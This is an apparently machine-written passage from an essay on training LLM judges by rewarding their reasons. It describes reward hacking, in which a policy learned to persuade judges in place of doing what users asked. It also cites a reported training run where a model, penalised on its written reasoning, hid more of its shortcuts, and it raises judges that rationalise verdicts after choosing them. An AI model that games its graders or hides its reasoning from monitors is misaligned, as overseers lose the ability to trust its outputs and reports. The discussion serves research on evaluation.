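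The last row of the table doesn't show that reasoning solves the problem, because a policy trained this way can score highly without improving. Liu and colleagues read the responses of one such policy and found that it had learned to exploit the judges. In the roughly 100 examples they inspected, instead of doing what the user had asked, it wrote text that persuaded a judge to score it highly. gpt-oss-120B also scored such responses highly, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

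The same policy, built on the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 was the judge. Wang and colleagues measured their creative-writing gain on the same part of the benchmark. Nothing suggests that their policy used such tricks, but its score alone can't rule them out.

More reasoning did make the judges harder to exploit, or at least slower to fail. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. When gpt-oss-120B scored the resulting policies, those trained with the 43-token judge lost the most and those trained with the 982-token judge did best. However, this comparison relies on gpt-oss-120B, which the policies later fooled.

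The study doesn't test the four methods described above. Its judges copied a stronger model's reasoning or earned rewards for matching that model's scores, but none earned rewards for sound reasoning. gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1 also date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

### Better checking or better-looking reasons?

The main objection to rewarding reasons is that a judge may learn to write reasons that score well without changing how it reaches its verdicts. Suppose that, in the group of eight judgments, the judge guesses at common faults, such as overlong slogans, whenever it doesn't check, and that these reasons also score 0.6. All six correct judgments then receive the same reward, and the advantages return to 0.58 and −1.73, as in outcome-only training. The reward favours checking only if guessed reasons score lower than those based on checking.

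Wang and colleagues' reward doesn't fully discourage guessing. Reasons that match nothing don't lower average precision if they come after the last match, and the five-reason limit doesn't apply during training. A judge can therefore add speculative complaints to the end of its list without lowering its reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a related problem from training a policy at Google. One run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had changed what the model wrote more than what it did, which is why Google doesn't penalise written reasoning.

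The comparison with judges is imperfect. The easiest way for the policy to avoid the penalty was to leave something out, but a judge rewarded for its reasons has to make specific claims. It is hard to state the length of a slogan correctly, for example, without looking at the slogan. A reward for true, specific claims should therefore be harder to earn without checking than a penalty is to avoid by omission.

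Even true reasons can be added after the judge has chosen a verdict, though. A judge might choose B for its heading, then count the characters and report the lengths accurately. Whenever the heading is true, the verdict is right, the reasons are sound and all four methods give the judge full reward. Kumar, Feng and Tang had a similar worry about MJ1's consistency reward, since a judge's notes can be coherent without determining its verdict.

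STEP-GRM's frozen probe partly addresses the objection. A judge can't get a full score by giving its preferred response a win on every criterion, because the probe isn't given the judge's preference. Since the probe is frozen, training also can't shift it toward the judge's verdicts. With the probe in the reward, the judge's agreement with it held steady during training instead of collapsing.

But the probe is also a judge, so it can be lazy too. It sees both responses in full, so the heading "Under 100 Characters" could sway it on the length criterion, as it could the main judge. It was also trained on evaluations in which the larger model judged every criterion and named a winner in the same text. If that model tended to favour its winner on every criterion, the probe may have learned to do the same. DECERT has the same weakness, since another language model decides whether each claim is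 sound. A program that counts characters would be a better probe for claims about length.

The probe also doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the criteria. STEP-GRM earns its outcome reward for naming the right winner either way, so it could judge every criterion carefully and still pick the longer response. DECERT's decision-support score and Wang and colleagues' product both discourage verdicts that conflict with the stated reasons, but neither shows that the reasons came before the verdict.

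The gains in accuracy are the best evidence that training changed more than the judges' wording. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style, and all three groups that used it saw an improvement. Learning to write more convincing reasons wouldn't by itself make a judge right more often. But human reasons, Gemini's explanations and a larger model's verdicts all contain information about what makes a response good, and the outcome-only judges didn't receive it. Training with this information may have improved accuracy by teaching the judges what to look for, without making them check more carefully.

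DECERT's edited responses don't settle this either, because Sun and colleagues measured whether the rationale changed, not whether the verdict did. They acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the judge decides. A more informative test would keep B's heading, lengthen its slogans to 150 characters and see which response the trained judge picks. A judge that chooses by the heading and counts afterwards would still pick B, even if that contradicted its own count.
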